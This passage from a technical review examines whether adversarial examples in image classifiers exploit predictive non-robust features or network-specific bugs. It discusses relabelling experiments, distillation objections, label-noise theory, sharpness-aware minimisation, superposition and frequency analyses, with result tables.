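In the first experiment's control, a standard model supplies g, and the finished image still looks like the picture it started from. About nine in ten labels would therefore look wrong to a person, such as "frog" on a picture of a truck. A model trained on this dataset nevertheless classified 87.68% of ordinary test images correctly, so it must have learned the classes from features in the pictures that people don't notice. Step 3 doesn't limit how much the pixels may change, though, so the control can't show that these features are small enough for an attacker to change.

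For the relabelling test, Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard model and chose a target class for each training image. They then ran 100 steps of PGD to make the model assign the image to that class, while limiting how much the image could change. On CIFAR-10, the change could have an ℓ2 length of at most 0.5. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a change of that length, spread evenly, moves each number by about two of the 255 brightness steps. They saved the altered image with the target class as its label. Then they trained a new model from scratch on these images alone and tested it on clean images with the correct labels.

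The two versions of the dataset differ in how each image's target class is chosen. In the random version, each image gets any of the ten classes with equal probability, so about a tenth of the images keep their own label by chance. A picture of a frog is as likely to be labeled "ship" as "frog", so the visible content doesn't help predict the label. In the shifted version, each class gets the label of the next class in a fixed order, and the last class gets the label of the first, so no image keeps its own label.

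| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Adversarial examples, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Adversarial examples, shifted targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet contains larger photographs in nine groups, such as dogs, birds and insects, and the limit there was 3. A random guess would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 11% on Restricted ImageNet. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes in Restricted ImageNet, so if the images keep those proportions, the percentages in the second column mostly measure how well the models recognise dogs. But a model couldn't have scored 64.4% by always guessing the most common label in its training data, because in the shifted version no picture of a dog is labelled "dog".

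Other researchers have reproduced the result. Crawford and colleagues got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with shifted targets on CIFAR-10, and *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* applies the test to medical images. Ilyas and colleagues also tested their models on CIFAR-10.1, a separate test set that others collected later, and got 55% with random targets and 44% with shifted targets. This suggests that the models had not only fitted peculiarities of the original test set.

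### Robust features that leak into the random version

The accuracy in the random version could have a less interesting source, because an attack can slightly strengthen robust features and a new model might learn from them. Ilyas et al. gave a small example in their reply to this objection. Suppose that a feature f is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attacker can change it by up to 0.1. The feature is robust, since a change of 0.1 can't alter its sign.

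With random targets, half of the images labelled "cat" are cats and half are dogs, so f averages 0 under that label. The attack then pushes each of them towards "cat", which raises f to 1.1 for the cats and −0.9 for the dogs. The average is now 0.1 under the label "cat" and, by the same process, −0.1 under "dog". The feature is now weakly correlated with the new labels, in the same direction as with the true labels, so a model that learns from it will do well on clean cats and dogs.

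With two classes, shifting the targets swaps the labels, so every image labelled "cat" is a picture of a dog. The attack raises f only from −1 to −0.9, so a model that learns from f will learn that negative values mean "cat" and will misclassify clean images.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured the effect on CIFAR-10. He trained a robust linear classifier, which computes one weighted sum of the pixels for each of the ten classes, and verified mathematically that these sums are robust to changes of length 0.25. He then trained a linear model on the relabelled images, using only the ten sums as input. Its accuracy on the clean test set was 23.5% with random targets and 6.81% with shifted targets, compared with 10% for guessing.

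Goh compared the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which matches the result for Restricted ImageNet. The corresponding figure for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, so the leak could account for a larger share than his comparison suggests. He also called the 23.5% a weak lower bound, because a robust deep network might use leaked cues that ten weighted sums do not capture.

In their appendix, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the relabelled datasets by attacking a robust model instead of the standard one. Small changes hardly ever alter a robust model's prediction, so these images should contain few non-robust features that point to the target class. A new model trained on them reached 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with shifted ones. The 25.2% is close to Goh's figure and may well have the same cause.

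### Why the shifted version is the stronger evidence

In the shifted version, a new model can learn to predict its training labels in two ways. It can use the visible content, for example by learning that pictures of frogs have the next label in the order, a rule that is right for every training image. Or it can use the small changes that the attack made. The first rule fails on every clean test image because it always gives the next class. So if the model classifies clean images correctly, it must have learned to do so from the small changes.

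To see how far the models followed each rule, Ilyas and colleagues also scored them against shifted test labels:

| Model attacked to build the shifted dataset | Correct test labels | Shifted test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Robust | 5.8% | 65.5% |

When the images came from an attack on a standard model, the new model predicted the correct class far more often than the class suggested by the visible content. When they came from an attack on a robust model, it predicted the class suggested by the visible content far more often. Engstrom and colleagues used this comparison against the suggestion that PGD might leak only a faint trace of non-robust features into the images. They argued that the new model would still have relied mainly on the visible content if the trace were that faint.

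The artificial data from the previous section, with one reliable coordinate and 2,500 weak ones, show how a fragile pattern can outweigh a reliable one. With two classes, the shifted label t is −y. Suppose the attack moves only the weak coordinates and reverses their mean from 0.05y to −0.05y, which equals 0.05t. The weak coordinates then relate to t exactly as they relate to y in clean data.

The reliable coordinate now agrees with the label only 10% of the time. The best classifier for this relabelled data gives that coordinate a weight with the wrong sign, but it gives the weak coordinates much more combined influence and still gets about 98% of clean inputs right.

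Objects of the target class that happen to appear in the photographs can't explain the shifted result. The label "horse" would be partly right for a photograph of a frog with a horse in the background, but such accidents are too rare to outweigh a visible rule that holds for the whole training set.

### Is the new model a copy of the old one?

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, raised a different objection. A standard model helped to make the relabelled dataset, so the dataset contains information about that model, which the new model may recover. This would be distillation, which means training one model to imitate another from its outputs. Wallace argued that if the test is a case of distillation, it doesn't need adversarial changes to work.

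He supported this with three experiments. In the first, he trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He labelled the training images with its predictions and threw away those it got right. This left 18,768 unaltered photographs, each with a wrong label. A new network trained only on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the correctly labelled test set.

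Wallace trained a network on handwritten digits and used it to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the labelled clothing classified 91.04% of real digits correctly, and 94.5% after he adjusted the brightness and contrast of the clothing pictures to match the digits.

The third experiment used 32 random points in a square, each with a random label. A small network memorised all the labels. Wallace attacked this network to make adversarial examples, then trained a second network on them with their wrong labels. The second network gave 23 of the 32 original points their correct labels, where guessing would give 16. The original labels had no pattern to learn, so the second network can only have picked up what the first had memorised.

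In their reply, the authors accepted part of this but distinguished copying a network's weights from learning the same features. They argued that the new model can't be copying weights, because the test also works when it has a different architecture, whose weights don't correspond to those of the old model. Learning the same features is what they had claimed all along. In Wallace's first experiment, a half-trained network may have called a horse a frog because the background was green. Green backgrounds really are more common in pictures of frogs, so a model trained on the wrong label still learns something true. In their view, a model learns from the adversarial examples in the same way, and the new model does well only because the old one used features that work on new images.

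This reply answers Wallace's third experiment better than it answers the other two. In that experiment, the second network was tested on the same points that the first had memorised. In the relabelling test, the new model is tested on photographs that neither model has seen, so even a perfect copy of a network that had only memorised its training data would fail.

The experiments also differ in where the information comes from. In Wallace's first two, the images are unchanged, and everything the new network learns about the old one comes from the labels. In the shifted version of the relabelling test, the labels follow from the original classes by a fixed rule and contain no information about the old model. Whatever the new model learned from the old one must have come through the pixel changes, which have a length of at most 0.5. Wallace showed that a model can learn from wrong labels without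 adversarial changes, but this doesn't mean the changes have no effect in a dataset where nothing else indicates the correct class.

The authors added that a few labelled points are enough to reconstruct a linear classifier but not a deep network, which can fit far more patterns than there are training images. They cited other researchers' failed attempt to recover a ResNet-18 network from its predictions on random noise. They also pointed to Nakkiran's adversarial bugs, images that fool the old model just as well. The labels on these images agree with the old model's predictions, yet a new model trained on them learns almost nothing that helps on clean images. If agreement with the old model were enough, both kinds of dataset should work.

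The use of other architectures is less decisive than the reply suggests. It rules out copying of the weights, but image networks with different designs may still share tendencies that have little to do with the data, and a new network could pick up such a tendency from the old one. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a shifted dataset built with a ResNet-50. The architectures that did best on clean images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the ResNet-50. Ilyas and colleagues read this as a sign that the networks learn the same non-robust features. Five architectures are weak evidence of a trend, and a network that resembles the ResNet-50 for any reason might both do well on clean images and be fooled more often. However, resemblance alone does not explain the accuracy, because a shared tendency raises accuracy on new photographs only if it tracks a real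 difference between the classes.

### How a small change can carry a whole classifier

Later theory suggests that copying and learning features are two descriptions of one process. A linear classifier with two classes shows the idea. Let w be its list of weights. To push an image x towards the target t, which is +1 or −1, the best attack of length ε adds ε · t · w/‖w‖. Now multiply every altered image by its new label and take the average over the dataset. Since t² = 1, the result is

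average of t · x + ε · w/‖w‖.

If the targets are random, the first term shrinks towards zero as the number of images grows, because the visible contents of the images cancel out. The second term stays the same and is a rescaled copy of the old classifier's weights. Each change to an image is tiny, but the contributions of these changes all point the same way and add up. If every label is swapped, the first term does not shrink and points towards the wrong class, so the second term must outweigh it for the new classifier to be correct.

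Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer. They assumed that the training images are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two images' pixel values is close to zero. Under this assumption, the network separates the classes with a linear boundary, and the attack's change to an image is a weighted sum of all the training images, with positive weights for one class and negative weights for the other, so every adversarial example contains a little information about the whole labelled dataset.

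For random targets, they showed that the new network agrees with the old one on most inputs once there are enough images, except those that closely resemble a few training images and are unlike all the rest. The proof also works when the attacker starts from pure noise, which has no background objects that could leak information. For shifted labels, they also had to assume that standard classifiers concentrate on non-robust features. Their theory therefore explains the random version more fully than the shifted one, although the shifted version is the better evidence.

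A second paper by the same three authors, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), drops the assumption about the images and requires a very wide network instead. The two networks agree on an input if it lies far enough from both decision boundaries and the main terms in the networks' outputs have the same sign there. These conditions are easier to satisfy with more pixels, more images and larger changes. The paper also reports that a network trained only on mislabelled adversarial examples has reached 77% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, well above the 2019 figures.

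Both papers prove that the new network agrees with the old one, even if the old one is inaccurate. This fits Wallace's experiment with 32 points, where the second network reproduced labels the first had memorised. It also fits the reply to him, because if the old network works on new photographs, a copy of it will too. The proofs don't show whether the copied features are robust. The evidence on that is still the contrast between the shifted datasets built with standard models and those built with robust models.

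### How much a standard model depends on these features

The 43.7% does not measure how much of the standard model's 95.3% comes from non-robust features. PGD alters each image over 100 steps to make the standard model assign it to the target class, so the fragile patterns are probably stronger in the relabelled images than in natural ones, and a new model is more likely to learn them. But the visible content of the shifted images pushes the new model towards wrong answers, which lowers the score.

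The adversarially trained model depends much less on non-robust features, yet its accuracy on clean images is within about five points of the standard model's. This is further rough evidence that, on CIFAR-10, robust features may also predict most of what non-robust features predict.

All of these models learned from labelled images, and the patterns may be specific to that kind of training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that non-robust features are much less useful to models that learn from images without labels.

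## Adversarial examples that use no predictive feature

The relabelling test shows that ordinary attacks put predictive patterns into images, but not that every adversarial example contains one. Some may be adversarial bugs, which exploit only a quirk of one trained network. Most attempts to tell bugs from features have relied on transferability.

### Transfer as a sign of shared features

Two networks that start from different random weights should not develop the same accidental quirks, so an adversarial example that fools both has probably reversed a pattern that both learned from the data. Ilyas and colleagues use this reasoning to explain a trend across their five architectures, in which those that learned more from the relabelled images were also fooled more often by transferred attacks.

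However, the features that carry an attack from one network to another seem to depend on the training task as well as on the images. Li and colleagues compared networks trained on labels with networks trained to give similar representations to altered copies of a picture, to fill in hidden parts of a picture, or to remove noise from one. Adversarial examples made for one kind of training hardly fooled networks from another kind.

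Attacks on robust models also transfer better than attacks on standard models. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found this for standard target networks of other architectures, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found it for robust targets. Transfer is therefore not specific to attacks that use the faint patterns only standard models rely on. The finding is still compatible with the 2019 definitions, because a feature that resists a small attack can be non-robust under a larger one.

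### Attacks that fool only one model

Nakkiran tried to make adversarial examples that contain no features of the target class. He suspected that PGD adds such features. For example, planes usually appear against a blue sky, so an attack that makes a classifier label a picture of a dog as a plane may make the picture slightly bluer.

To avoid this, he trained one ResNet-18 to attack and ten more from fresh random weights. His attack looks for an image x, within the usual limit, that minimises

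L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y).

The first term is small when the attacked network f predicts the target class t, and the second is small when the ten other networks still predict the true class y. Extra blue would lower the first term but raise the second, so the search favours changes that affect only f.

Nakkiran then tested the images on a newly trained ResNet-18 and used them to repeat the shifted relabelling test. His limits on the perturbations were 8/255 per pixel and an ℓ2 length of 2.5, five times the ℓ2 limit in the 2019 test.

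| Attack | Fools f | Fools a new network | Relabelling test: correct labels | Relabelling test: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, per pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, per pixel | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His images fooled f almost as often as PGD images did, but they rarely fooled a new network. A network trained on them learned the misleading rule from the visible content and misclassified nearly every clean image.

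This test may have a flaw. The second term of the loss rewards changes that make the ten networks more certain of the true class, so the attack may have strengthened features of that class. In the shifted version, those features would push a new network further towards the misleading rule, and they might hide a weak trace of the target class. Crawford and colleagues also ran the random version, in which the true class is unrelated to the label and so can't mislead the new network. Accuracy on clean images was 11.3%, compared with 62.0% after training on ordinary PGD images and 10% for guessing. The changes therefore seem to contain almost nothing that predicts the target class.

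Ilyas and colleagues thought this result supported their view, because the images that failed to transfer were the ones from which a new network learned nothing, and the new dataset fitted the trend from their five architectures. Nakkiran agreed that non-robust features exist alongside bugs. He thought that standard PGD finds features, but that searching for bugs turns up many.

### Black and white squares

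Nakkiran also constructed a dataset that should contain no non-robust features under any reasonable definition that depends only on the data. Each image is a white square (pixels near +1) or a black square (pixels near −1), with random noise of up to 0.1 on each pixel. The label gives the colour, but 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule based on average brightness would still identify the colour under any attack that changes each pixel by less than 0.9.

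He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these squares. After one pass through the data, the network was robust. By the time it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to flip its prediction on almost every test image.

The wrong labels explain the difference. Any two white squares differ by at most 0.2 at each pixel, yet the network has to classify about one in ten white squares as black. Its output must therefore change sharply between similar images, and an attacker can exploit this on any nearby image. Nakkiran found that the network became vulnerable only when the training data had both wrong labels and pixel noise.

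*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports the same effect in further experiments. As the share of wrong labels grew, error under attack jumped, while error on clean images rose much more slowly. Stopping training early kept the network from memorising the wrong labels and made it less vulnerable.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, proved that this must happen to any classifier, given enough data. Suppose that N small balls, each of radius ρ/2, cover all possible inputs. With enough training examples, most inputs share a ball with a mislabelled example. The distance between them is then at most ρ, and since the classifier reproduces the wrong label, an attacker with limit ρ can simply move the input to that example. If a fraction η of the labels is wrong and the number of training examples is at least

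(8N/η) · log(2N/δ),

then with probability 1 − δ at least a quarter of inputs have an adversarial example. For 1,000 balls, 10% wrong labels and δ = 0.01, that comes to about a million training examples.

For images, N is so large that Paleka and Sanyal estimated the theorem would need about 10^784 MNIST digits at ρ = 0.2, while experiments show the effect with 50,000. They also proved that no bound covering every dataset and classifier can be much better. Much of the damage must therefore come from the way neural networks fit wrong labels. In their experiments, human labellers' mistakes did less harm than the same number of random errors, so label noise probably does less harm in real image datasets than the squares suggest.

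### How many ordinary adversarial examples are bugs?

Nakkiran designed his attack to find bugs, and Crawford and colleagues (2026) measured how often ordinary PGD finds them. For each network they attacked, they trained four more in the same way from different random weights and averaged the four sets of class probabilities. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance to measure how far this average moved between the original image and the adversarial one, then divided the result by the average distance between clean images of the two classes involved. A score near 1 means that the four networks' average prediction moves about as far as it would for a real change of class, while a score near 0 means that only the attacked network responds to the change.

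The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10, for ResNet-50s trained in four ways. SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation) is a training method that limits how steeply the loss rises around the final weights.

| Limit per pixel | Standard | SAM | Standard training on the robust dataset | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – | – |
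| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | 40.3% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 30.9% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 9.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | – | 3.5% |

Weak attacks on the standard model mostly found bugs, while strong attacks almost never did. Crawford and colleagues concluded that a bug often needs a smaller change than a feature does, and that PGD tends to find features once its limit allows them. Bugs still exist at a limit of 8/255, since it allows every change that 1/255 does. Nakkiran found one for nearly every image at 8/255.

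The cutoff of 0.10 is strict, so the table undercounts the adversarial examples that fail to transfer. If the four networks are almost certain about clean images, moving 2% of the probability from the true class to the target gives a score of about 0.1. Moving 40% gives about 0.5, even though the networks would still choose the true class. Crawford and colleagues think that bugs and feature-based examples lie on a continuum.

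The high shares for the adversarially trained model are also easy to misread, because few attacks on it succeed. With attacks limited to 5/255, it still classifies 78.8% of images correctly, so bugs affect at most about 9% of all images, compared with about 14% for the standard model. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the same calculation gives about 2.5% for the adversarially trained model and 18% for the standard one. Adversarial training thus seems to protect against bugs as well as features, though at this limit the protection is much clearer on SVHN than on CIFAR-10.

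In a separate test that did not use the four networks' scores, Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured finished adversarial examples with a limit of 16/255. They had made the same kinds of changes to the pictures during training, which encourages a network to use features that survive them. Ordinary PGD examples kept the target class 95.1% of the time. Examples made with Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them went back to the true class. The bugs occupy narrow pockets around particular images, so almost any disturbance moves the image out of them.

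### Sharpness-aware minimisation

The narrowness of these pockets suggested a link to sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Adversarial training minimises the worst loss over small changes to the image, and SAM minimises the worst loss over small changes to the weights. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* that SAM also makes image classifiers harder to attack. With changes to the image limited to an ℓ2 norm of 32/255, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 3.4% to 25.4%, and clean accuracy rose from 76.0% to 78.7%. Adversarial training reached 52.4% to 57.5% under attack, but its clean accuracy was at most 64.2%.

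Zhang and colleagues attributed the gain to robust features. They proved that, on the artificial data with one reliable coordinate and many weak ones, SAM gives the reliable coordinate more relative weight. But the predicted effect is tiny. If the weak coordinates have a mean of 0.05, adversarial training against changes of 0.025 doubles the reliable coordinate's relative weight. By their approximation, SAM with weight changes of up to 0.1 raises it by about 0.7%.

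Crawford and colleagues gave a different explanation. They followed the gradients of the four other networks, which should lead towards shared features, and measured how large a change was needed to fool the attacked network. The average was 0.013 per pixel for both the standard and SAM models and 0.051 for the adversarially trained one, so SAM had not made the features harder to reverse. But far fewer of the successful attacks on the SAM model were bugs, and its accuracy at 1/255 was 79.1%, compared with 66.5% for the standard model.

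The figure of 0.013 is about 3.3/255, which fits the table, where attacks on the standard model change from bugs to features between 3/255 and 5/255. The comparison with SAM may overstate its protection, because the four other networks were also trained with SAM. If SAM makes separately trained networks more alike, they might share some quirks, which would raise the scores without removing any bugs. But the higher accuracy at 1/255 suggests that at least part of the protection is real.

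### Why the robust dataset falls short

Fewer than 10% of the successful attacks at 8/255 scored below 0.10, so most of them changed something that the other networks had also learned. This suggests that bugs don't explain most of the large gap in robustness between standard training on the robust dataset and adversarial training, even though nothing in the dataset guards against quirks of the trained network.

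To find out what the new model had learned, Crawford and colleagues used it to rebuild the images again. If its features had been robust, the rebuilt images should have looked like the class on their labels, as pictures built from an adversarially trained network do. Instead, they looked like the pictures the procedure had started from, as in the 2019 control dataset. Crawford and colleagues concluded that a robust feature can consist partly of useful, non-robust ones, and that a model given standard training on the rebuilt images relearns them. They judged the second set of images only by eye, but the scores also support their conclusion.

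### Superposition

Neither transfer nor a sharp loss explains why a network has bugs at all. One proposal comes from research on how networks store information, where a feature is anything a network represents as a direction in its activation space, whether or not it predicts a label. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but it can store more features if their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. The overlaps usually cause little interference because most features are absent from any one input, so few are active together. An attacker can increase the interference by activating many features at once.

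*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in a small network that compresses a list of inputs x and rebuilds it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, b is a list of constants, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Suppose 100 directions of length 1 are spread evenly over 20 dimensions. The dot product of any two is then typically about 0.2 in size. Leaving aside b and ReLU, a change of 0.01 in one input moves the rebuilt value of another by about 0.002. If an attacker changes the 99 other inputs by 0.01 each, choosing every sign to push the target's rebuilt value the same way, the effects add up to about 0.2. Changing the target's own input by 0.01 has only a twentieth of that effect.

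In the 2022 experiments, vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, but the paper left open how far this explains adversarial examples in practice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argued that superposition may be the main cause.

They trained 30 such networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, varying how often each feature appeared. Rarer features led to more superposition, and more superposition made the networks easier to attack, except for a dip where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the superposition. In the pair of networks they examined most closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the standard network as in the robust one.

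Nobody can yet set the level of superposition in a real image network, so Gorton and Lewis varied the robustness of such networks and looked for signs of superposition. They fitted sparse autoencoders to ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes each set of activations as a combination of a few directions from a long list. The autoencoders described the activations of robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis read as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 directions on average, and images attacked with PGD activated 351. An attack that exploits overlaps between features should activate more directions, but an autoencoder fitted to ordinary images might respond similarly to any unusual activations.

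Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. They also used sparse autoencoders, but to estimate how many features a layer effectively represents per unit. Adversarial training raised this number to as much as twice its original value when the network had two classes to tell apart, but often lowered it, by up to 60%, when there were ten. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features while the deepest layers ended up with as many as four times more. Networks with spare capacity seem to become robust by adding features. Robustness evidently doesn't require less superposition, although both studies rely on indirect measures and so can't establish how much a real network contains.

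In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied the final layer of a classifier, where each class has a known direction. Their artificial task has a rule that gives the true class of any input, so they could check that an attack had not changed the right answer. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, the attacks matched the pattern that the overlaps between class directions predict.

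Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer into vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. An attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The overlaps between class directions predicted such side effects well when the layer compressed the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two dimensions (correlation 0.89), but poorly when it had ten dimensions (0.16). They concluded that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also cautions that deriving a formula for an attack through overlaps in the toy models doesn't show that overlaps are the source of the vulnerability.

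### Does superposition replace non-robust features?

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, published in August 2026, tries to join the two accounts. It proposes that adversarial training makes a network abandon its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and therefore less overlap. The test uses the same toy network, with 30 robust features scaled up by a factor of 6 and 70 non-robust features scaled down to 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped all 70 non-robust features and no others at all four levels of sparsity, while the standard network dropped none at two of those levels.

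The match is weaker evidence than it seems. At the highest sparsity in the study, the attack has a length of about 1, five times the largest value a faint feature can take. A network under such an attack loses little by ignoring the faint features, regardless of what they represent. The task also has no labels, so the experiment can't show that the network stopped using patterns that predict a class.

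Non-robust features concern what in the data predicts the label, while superposition concerns how a network stores what it has learned. Superposition is one way bugs can arise, because a perturbation that shifts many unrelated features can change the prediction without reversing any pattern that separates the classes. The two accounts conflict only over how much of the vulnerability each explains, and the evidence from real networks falls well short of showing that superposition is the main cause.

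Superposition makes transfer between models, of images or of graphs, weaker evidence of a shared predictive pattern than it seemed in 2019. In the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, only 5% of attacks transferred between networks when the inputs were unrelated to one another, but 98% transferred when strong correlations in the data forced every network into the same arrangement of directions. These attacks left the true class unchanged and worked because the networks had too few dimensions, so they are bugs that many networks share. Under the score that Crawford and colleagues use, they would count as features.

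The relabelling test is better evidence, but it doesn't measure what produces an attack's effect. In the example with 100 features and 20 dimensions, the most effective change of a given ℓ2 length raises the target's own input most and shifts each of the others by about a fifth as much. Only a fifth of the total effect comes through the target's own input, and the rest comes from the overlaps. A new network trained on many such examples could still learn which input belongs to which class, because that input changes most, and always in the same direction. Gorton and Lewis explain the 2019 result similarly, though they did not run the test themselves.

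## What non-robust image features look like and where they help

The relabelling test shows that a new model can learn to classify photographs from the small changes made by an attack. But those changes look like noise, so the test doesn't show which patterns the model learned. An early guess was that the patterns were fine detail, because people overlook fine detail and its contrast is so low that a small change could overwrite it. Researchers tested this guess by splitting images into frequencies.

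### Image frequency

Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns with different widths and directions. A wave's frequency is the number of stripes that fit across the image. Low frequencies make up broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies make up sharp edges and fine texture. For an image x with M × N pixels, the discrete Fourier transform computes how much of each wave the image contains:

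F(u, v) = Σ x(m, n) · e^(−2πi(um/M + vn/N)).

The sum runs over all pixels (m, n), and u and v are the numbers of stripes in the two directions. The size of the complex number F(u, v) is the wave's strength, and its angle gives the position of the stripes. A low-pass filter sets F to zero for frequencies above some cutoff and converts the result back into a picture, which looks blurred. A high-pass filter keeps only the waves above the cutoff.

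Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested classifiers on filtered ImageNet photographs. After a severe high-pass filter, the pictures looked almost blank to a person, yet a model classified more than 50% of them correctly. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so guessing would give about 0.1%. After a severe low-pass filter, which left only blobs of colour, a model reached just over 30% accuracy. With a milder low-pass filter that kept about 4% of the frequencies, a model reached 70.8%, compared with 76.2% on unfiltered photographs.

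So fine detail that people can't see predicts the class, though coarse detail carries much of the same information. These models were trained only on filtered images, so the experiment measures what the images contain, not what an ordinary model uses. It also doesn't involve an attack, so it can't show that the fine detail is non-robust.

### Which frequencies attacks change

Several groups tried to stop attacks by removing high frequencies, for example with blurring or JPEG compression, without success. Yin and colleagues explained that such defences shouldn't be expected to work, because attacks aren't limited to high frequencies. When they attacked a standard model with PGD, the changes were spread about evenly over all frequencies. Photographs have a smaller share of high frequencies, which may be how the guess about fine detail arose. The changes that fooled an adversarially trained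 model were mostly low-frequency. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, they added single waves of equal ℓ2 norm to the images, and the standard model made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. An attacker who expects a blur can therefore use frequencies that the blur doesn't remove.

The most effective attack frequencies vary between datasets. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) restricted PGD to chosen frequencies. Against standard models, high frequencies worked best on CIFAR-10, while low and middle ones mattered most on ImageNet and on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of it. Shrinking the ImageNet photographs didn't remove the difference, so resolution alone doesn't explain it.

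They also trained models on images from which they had randomly deleted 90% of the frequencies in the lowest quarter of the range. This lowered accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, about 10 on TinyImageNet and about 35 on ImageNet. Deleting the highest quarter had little effect on accuracy except on CIFAR-10. Attacks thus seem to work best at the frequencies a model gets its information from, as one would expect if attacks reverse useful features. However, three datasets are little evidence for such a pattern, and a model might be sensitive to a frequency without relying on it.

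Maiya and colleagues attributed the difference to the dataset alone because a second architecture gave the same results, but both architectures were convolutional. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, also tested vision transformers. They passed adversarial examples through low-pass filters with increasingly high cutoffs. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of convolutional networks rose to about 40% as the filters let through more of the image, then fell to zero as they let through the attack's middle and high frequencies. The accuracy of transformers began to fall at lower cutoffs. Different architectures can therefore be vulnerable at different frequencies on the same dataset. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) similarly concluded that both the dataset and the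 model's bias toward certain frequencies matter.

A feature may be a much smaller set of frequencies than a whole band. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023), one model recognised 94% of pictures of container ships from 1% of their frequencies. But its false positive rate was 0.64, so it seems to have labelled most other pictures as container ships too, which makes the 94% less impressive.

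Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, searched for such sets more efficiently. Their program samples many combinations of frequencies, keeps those from which a model can best recognise a class, and repeats the search within them at a finer scale. On ImageNet, it found classes that convolutional networks and transformers could recognise from about 5% of the frequencies. Five searches of a CIFAR-10 model gave different sets for "airplane". The filtered pictures all contained strips, but the strips ran in different directions. They concluded that visually similar patterns can consist of different frequencies. Most of the patterns they found on ImageNet were textures, which helped the models on new photographs but misled them on drawings and other renditions.

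### Fragile parts of visible patterns

A texture is often part of something people also use to recognise the object. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, proposed that many non-robust features are small parts of robust ones. For example, a robust feature might respond to the shape of a whole dog, and a non-robust one to the texture of its nose. The alternative is that non-robust features are accidents of the dataset, unrelated to the parts of the dog a person can see.

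To test this, they trained models on relabelled images, from which the models should learn only non-robust features. They then tested these models on images rebuilt from a robust network, in which only robust features should predict the class. If the two kinds of feature were separate, the models would have no useful features for predicting the class. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-9, a version of Restricted ImageNet with smaller images. The ranges cover four robust networks, trained with ℓ2 limits from 1/16 to 1.

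| Training labels | CIFAR-10, ordinary test images | CIFAR-10, rebuilt | ImageNet-9, ordinary test images | ImageNet-9, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random targets | 46.8% | 21.4–23.4% | 49.2% | 24.3–31.4% |
| Shifted targets | 21.9% | 11.1–14.3% | 38.3% | 21.8–24.4% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

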